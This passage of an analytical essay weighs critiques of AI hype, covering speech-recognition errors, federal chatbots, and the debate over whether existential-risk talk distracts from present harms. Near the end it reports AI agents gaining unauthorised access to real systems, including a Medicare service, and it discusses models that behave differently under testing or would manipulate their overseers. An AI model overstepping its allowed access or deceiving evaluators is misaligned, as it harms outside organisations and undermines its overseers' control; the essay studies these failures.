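| Good phone line | 49.29 | 84.33 |

Ethio-ASR-Amharic recognises only Amharic, while Meta's OmniASR models cover more than 1,600 languages. The Amharic model had the lowest average error across all eight test conditions, 46.57%, compared with 53.98% for the runner-up, a recogniser for several Ethiopian languages. Its performance also varied much less than that of OmniASR-LLM-7B, which was better in the studio but nearly useless on the phone. On the worst phone line, however, another OmniASR model had an error of 68.03%, compared with 79.36% for the Amharic model.

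Specialisation therefore helped on average, but not everywhere, and no system was good enough to run a telephone service unsupervised. More varied training data also helped. Marilign and colleagues trained the Amharic model further on a larger dataset, some of it artificially distorted, and cut its error rate on the worst line from 79.4% to 60.7%. The tests count all errors together, so they do not show which model produces more invented text.

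### Whether general-purpose models do anything well

The article's broadest claim, that "A tool that supposedly does everything won't be able to do anything well," is false. In July 2025, experimental general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, by solving five of its six problems.

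General language models also help with speech, the article's example. In the comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, the most accurate recognisers on both volunteers' recordings and phone recordings used a general language model as their decoder. On the phone recordings, the best of them had an error rate of 4.73%, compared with 7.79% for Whisper-large-v3. The most accurate recognisers all combine the language model with a separate component that processes sound, so the result supports using general models inside specialised tools rather than one model for everything.

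A narrower claim still holds, which is that a model's success at one task is little evidence of its reliability at another. A version of Qwen3-ASR achieved that 4.73%, but Qwen3-ASR also wrote text for a quarter of the noise-only files. An agency would therefore have to test a model on the agency's own tasks before relying on it.

Voting information is closer to the government work that worried Hadgu and Gebru. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a venture of the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, asked election officials and other experts to rate five leading models' answers to voters' questions. The raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta objected that the testers had used a developer interface to its model instead of its public chatbot. The models tested are long out of date, so the error rate in 2026 may be quite different.

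The voting test still raises a doubt about the third step of the argument, which assumes that machines do better on well-defined tasks. The rules for voting are public and exact, yet the models often got them wrong. Whether someone can easily check the output may matter more than whether the task is well defined. An examiner can check a proof line by line, but a voter can check a chatbot's answer only by looking up the official rules, which makes the answer pointless.

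### What became of the federal chatbots

According to Fortune (2025), DOGE gave about 1,500 government workers a chatbot called GSAi in March 2025, while it was cutting federal jobs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, presented the chatbot as an aid. The trade publication FedScoop quoted a comparison between providing the chatbot and giving every worker a personal computer. GSA says early prototypes, including a chatbot, led to USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can use AI models.

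The government has since expanded its use of such tools. USAi opened in August 2025 as a free service for experiments, but agencies have had to pay for it since September 2026 (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). That month GSA also agreed to a ChatGPT deal that runs through 2028 (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). The health department is planning a pilot for staff who need more than chatbots (Kelley, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*, 2026). The federal personnel office is testing a chatbot that answers questions about public workforce data (FedScoop, *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data*, 2026).

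None of these reports describes a chatbot taking over a federal employee's job. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves staff an average of about two hours a week. The estimate does not cover errors.

Will's article also points to a danger that the replacement argument partly misses. Experts may be lost to budget cuts, and the remaining staff may then rely on chatbots without time to check them. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Agriculture Department, said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking what AI does. He would instead give AI agents very limited permissions and monitor the networks they use. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping human review. Rojas was speaking about IT rather than benefit payments, and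 other departments may not be in the same position.

Hadgu and Gebru argue that invented sentences are dangerous because readers can't tell from fluent text that it is wrong. *Calm-Whisper* treats inventions that occur within speech as less serious, arguing that reviewers can usually recognise them and filter them out, though this works only where someone reviews the transcripts.

### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

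Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, warned against excessive pessimism about AI in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. In one of Bowman's examples, a 2017 study, researchers confused reading-comprehension systems by automatically altering test passages. On one set of these passages, the best system in the study scored 39 out of 100, and a 2019 model scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Bowman also criticised a 2021 paper that Gebru co-wrote, for drawing conclusions about language understanding from tests built around models' failures.

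Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming does harm. People who run an AI system and see it work for their purposes will stop trusting critics who call it useless, and may then ignore those critics' accurate warnings about bias or injury. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems, including any that might threaten human civilisation.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Hadgu and Gebru name Whisper, but treat its failures as evidence about chatbots in general. They do not say that the tests dated from 2023 or that most of the failures had since disappeared. Nobody designed the clips to trick Whisper. Hadgu and Gebru also omit that about 41% of the clips came from speakers with aphasia, but this matters little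 because the failure rate for other speakers was still 1.2%.

The best reply on Hadgu and Gebru's behalf is that people are harmed by the models actually in use, which are often not the best ones. Fortune (2024) reported that people had downloaded one version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in a month, and that companies had built it into call centres and voice assistants. When OpenAI improves its own service, the copies other companies have already installed stay the same. Also, an agency that trusts AI too little loses some time itself, while one that trusts it too much may wrongly stop payments to someone who never chose to deal with a chatbot. Bowman accepts part of this, writing that hype is real and can encourage reckless use where the stakes are high.

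This reply is a good reason to publicise the failures of old models while people still use them, but it does not show that a general tool can do nothing well. A State Department employee who saves two hours a week with StateChat has good reason to reject that claim, and may then dismiss the warning about invented transcripts too.

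## Existential risk, present harms and the alignment debate

Critics of AI hype often run four claims together:

1. Companies exaggerate what AI can do.
2. The harm that AI systems already do deserves more attention.
3. Talk of existential risk takes attention away from that harm.
4. The existential risk from AI is very small.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but puts current problems first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) calls the danger real but says other AI risks are more urgent. Both call for more work on present harms without dismissing the possibility of extinction.

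### Where Hadgu stands

Hadgu argues that companies exaggerate. In his 2025 lecture *Beyond AI Hype*, he offered a "reality check" of chatbots, search engines and social media platforms in languages of the Horn of Africa. He also warned that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, can be manipulated.

Hadgu argues for attending to present harms mostly through examples, such as poor translations of everyday speech and invented sentences in transcripts. He came closest to stating the argument outright in 2023, when he and colleagues urged other researchers to support small organisations that serve their own communities. His hopes for technology also concern everyday life. In Delaney Rebernik's article for Design Observer, he imagines his parents in Tigray telling bedtime stories to his young son in Berlin, who will probably prefer English.

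Hadgu appears never to have said in public whether talk of existential risk is a distraction, or how likely the risk is. He and Gebru complain of "unbridled AI hype" in their Scientific American article but do not mention extinction. Elsewhere, Gebru has described warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

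### The distraction argument

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a well-known version of the argument in 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft and deepfake pornography, and helps hate speech spread in languages other than English.
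2. AI companies prefer to talk about extinction. Hundreds of industry leaders signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.
3. The research behind this talk is poor, because companies write or fund much of it and outsiders cannot reproduce it.
4. Regulators who believe it will spend their effort on imaginary scenarios instead of real harm.

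Few people on either side dispute that AI does harm now. The account of who is talking about extinction is less well supported. Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, in TIME, that most signatories were academics who did not work in the industry. This makes an industry ploy less likely, though the executives who signed may still have had commercial motives.

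The attack on the research matters most, because attention to a danger is a distraction only if the danger doesn't deserve it. If extinction were a serious possibility, a regulator working on it would be doing necessary work, and the complaint would be that there were too few regulators. Hanna and Bender's argument therefore requires the risk to be negligible, or at least much smaller than the attention it gets. They do think it is negligible. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Bender said of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, "I think it's never gonna happen!"

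Hanna and Bender's doubts about the evidence resemble Hadgu's. Hanna objected to an Anthropic co-founder's use of SWE-bench, a programming test on which the best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. She said that success on such tests may not carry over to real work, and Bender added that the answers may have been in the training data. Both objections are fair for a single benchmark, but memorised answers cannot explain success on new problems, such as those that general-purpose models solved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Hanna and Bender's 2023 claim that language models cannot reason is no longer tenable.

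Hanna also dismissed the claim that AI companies are automating their own research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had forecast at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Hanna replied that such numbers come out of nowhere. A forecast isn't proof, but many accounts of how people might lose control of AI begin with AI that improves itself. If Clark is right, there will be one less reason to rule out extinction.

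### Whether regulators have lost time

Bender and Hanna's best evidence that officials are paying attention comes from the US Senate. One of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums was entirely about existential risk, and Sanders, who used to concentrate on labour, has taken up the subject. But the other eight forums covered other topics, and Sanders complained at his own event that the Senate had never seriously discussed the danger. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, suggested a more plausible way that officials could be distracted. She said, without giving figures, that effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

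In November 2026 the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complained that leading Democrats were drawing closer to "AI safety" grifters after voters had rejected data centres. This again suggests that officials are listening, but it does not identify any work on present harms that they dropped to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for such effects and found little support for them. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, which they attribute more to the success of ChatGPT than to talk of extinction. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because the legislature had already spent time passing the bill. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.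 Swoboda and colleagues nevertheless concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, money spent on cleaning training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

Brauner and Chan reply that the two kinds of danger have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. They cite software that a health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software used past spending as a measure of need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Another cause is that competition and weak accountability encourage companies to release systems before testing them properly. Their remedies include independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more money for safety and for research on social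 effects.

This fits some of Hadgu's cases. Whisper fails to behave as intended when it invents sentences, and Meta's publicity for NLLB-200 is partly a result of competition. It fits the Tigray moderation study less well, because the platforms' main failing there was not hiring people who understood the conflict. An audit might expose this, but monitoring large computing centres would not. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

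### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested the distraction claim on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

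The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

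These are the changes in average rating among people who read the existential headlines, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
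| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If it had also distracted them from present harms, the other three rows should show falls, but only one figure does. That fall of 0.42 is the study's best evidence for distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some were likely to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

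The larger third study did not reproduce it. The published effect of +0.11 and its P value of 0.45 imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small fall is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 would be surprising. People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

The experiments measured what people felt after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but regulators have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hanna and Bender wrote their article mainly for policymakers, so their central worry remains untested.

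### How unlikely extinction would have to be

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". It argues that such a system would run into physical limits, and that people would have many chances to intervene first. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that people could do so afterwards, because the system could manipulate whoever was supposed to switch it off. If they are right, the essay's point about having many chances to intervene is a reason to start safety work early.

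The claim that extinction is "extremely unlikely" also needs a number. With 8 billion people alive, a probability of one in a thousand means an expected loss of 8 million lives, which most governments would consider worth preventing. One in a billion means an expected loss of 8 lives, which regulators could reasonably ignore. In a survey of machine learning researchers cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median estimate of the probability of an outcome such as extinction was 5%, supposing that AI reached human-level intelligence. Such estimates are guesses, but so is the claim that the danger is negligible, which requires a far lower probability.

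Some advocates also count future people. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru recalls someone telling her that AI safety must come first however tiny the chance of disaster, because so many people will live in the future, an argument she found ridiculous. Bender also makes fun of the figure of $10^{58}$ future people. With that many people, even a probability of $10^{-40}$ gives an expected loss of $10^{18}$ lives, so evidence about actual AI systems hardly affects the conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the argument. But someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can argue for AI safety without counting future people.

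### Systems without a defined scope

Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety that does not depend on how likely extinction is. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper about the ideologies they see behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), they point out that engineers test a product for its intended uses under the expected conditions. Developers describe AGI as something that could do almost any task in almost any setting, so nobody can list the uses and conditions to test. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

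Hadgu's case for task-specific systems overlaps with this. He and Gebru want developers to choose the design, training method and test data to suit the task. Bender and Hanna similarly approve of "well scoped, well tested" tools, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, a book extract on Literary Hub.

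The two arguments differ in what would refute them. Hadgu and Gebru say that a tool for everything will do nothing well, and general-purpose models have since done several things very well. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can test such a tool thoroughly, which could be true even if the tool works very well. Gebru and Torres's argument gets stronger as models improve, because people then use them for more kinds of work.

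Many people who worry about extinction hold a similar view. Brauner and Chan complain that economic pressure favours general systems over narrow ones that might be easier to control. The two camps disagree here mainly about why the problem matters.

A reasonable reply is that whoever deploys a general model can define its scope. A benefits office could test a chatbot on benefits questions and restrict it to those. This works fairly well for a system that only answers questions. It is harder for an agent, a model that acts through other software, because the agent may do its task in ways nobody thought to test.

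### AI agents that entered real systems

In 2026 that happened several times. Anthropic announced in July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, which TechSpot says involved six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice machine. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

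Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

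OpenAI had a similar case in Australia, where an agent researching public spending on medicines entered a Medicare statistics service without permission. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that OpenAI had no indication that the agent had seen patients' personal details. The breach took place in June, but OpenAI revealed it only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

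These incidents are both present harms and alignment failures, though the one in Australia did little damage. Anyone who separates the two subjects has to explain where such incidents belong. Bender and Hanna would probably blame people, since Hanna said on the podcast that talk of autonomous AI hides the responsibility of those who connect it to critical systems. In August, they put OpenAI's "cyber incident" in quotation marks in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* and turned to Sam Altman's boast that the singularity had arrived.

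Human error explains how Claude got online, but not as well what the models did there, since they continued despite evidence that their surroundings were real. The false instructions about a simulation may still account for much of their behaviour.

The Medicare case shows a limit to the remedy that Gebru, Torres and Hadgu favour. The agent already had a well-defined task, but not well-defined ways of carrying it out. Developers would have to restrict an agent's actions as well as its purpose.

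Australia plans a dedicated regulator and heavy penalties, and may require AI companies to report breaches. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks. Both measures resemble the audits that Brauner and Chan proposed to remedy present and future dangers, but they would do much less for someone who needs a reliable Tigrinya translation.

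### What this implies for safety tests

Two of Hadgu's complaints about translation and speech systems also seem to apply to safety testing, though he has not made the connection himself.

One complaint is about contaminated test data. Training a model on a published safety test, even by accident, may teach it to pass that test without making it safer elsewhere. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, even on a test it has never seen, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

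His other complaint is that fluent text hides errors. A model that can write a convincing transcript of words nobody said can also give a convincing but false account of how it would behave. For example, it might describe an attack as harmful when asked and still carry one out. A safety test has to record what an agent does, because its stated opinions may be poor evidence.

Hadgu's standard for translation companies would also apply to developers who call a model safe. They would have to say which tests they ran, whether those tests could have been in the model's training data, and under what conditions the model failed. Claiming more than that would be hype, even if the claim were about safety rather than ability. The same goes for critics who call a danger imaginary, to whom Bowman's warning about underclaiming applies.
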